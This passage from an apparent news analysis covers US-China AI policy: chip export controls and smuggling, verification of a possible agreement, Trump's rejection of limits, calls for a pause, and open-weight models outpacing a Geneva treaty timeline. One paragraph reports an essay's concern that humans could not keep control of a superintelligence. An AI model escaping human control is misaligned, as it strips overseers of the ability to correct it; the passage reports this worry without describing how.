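Their alternative also has a verification problem. Dodge and Hochberg describe how smugglers disguised the destination of servers with restricted chips, and at least eleven Chinese organisations sought access to such chips through cloud services. To stop this, the United States would have to know where the chips are and who uses them. If it could do that well enough to hold China back for years, inspectors could use many of the same methods to monitor an agreement.

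### Rules on use while development speeds ahead

Rules on use don't slow the development of AI, and some people in the industry think the present course of development is itself dangerous. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in an essay that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are, and that AI researchers would have to leave the "default path". VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

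Trump has ruled out such limits. He says the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle" the technology, which he calls "almost completely good", though he concedes that it has some bad elements and that people have to watch it. Before the September summit, he said he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position.

The Trump administration is willing to slow China's development. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Bessent presented the promise of human involvement in military operations as separate from this competition. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him freer to allow talks, but considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable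 future.

Advances in open-weight models put pressure on the experts in Geneva, who have until 2028 to produce their instrument. If open-weight models continue to trail the best closed ones by three to seven months, the models any army can download in 2028 will be well ahead of the best models that existed when the experts received their mandate.
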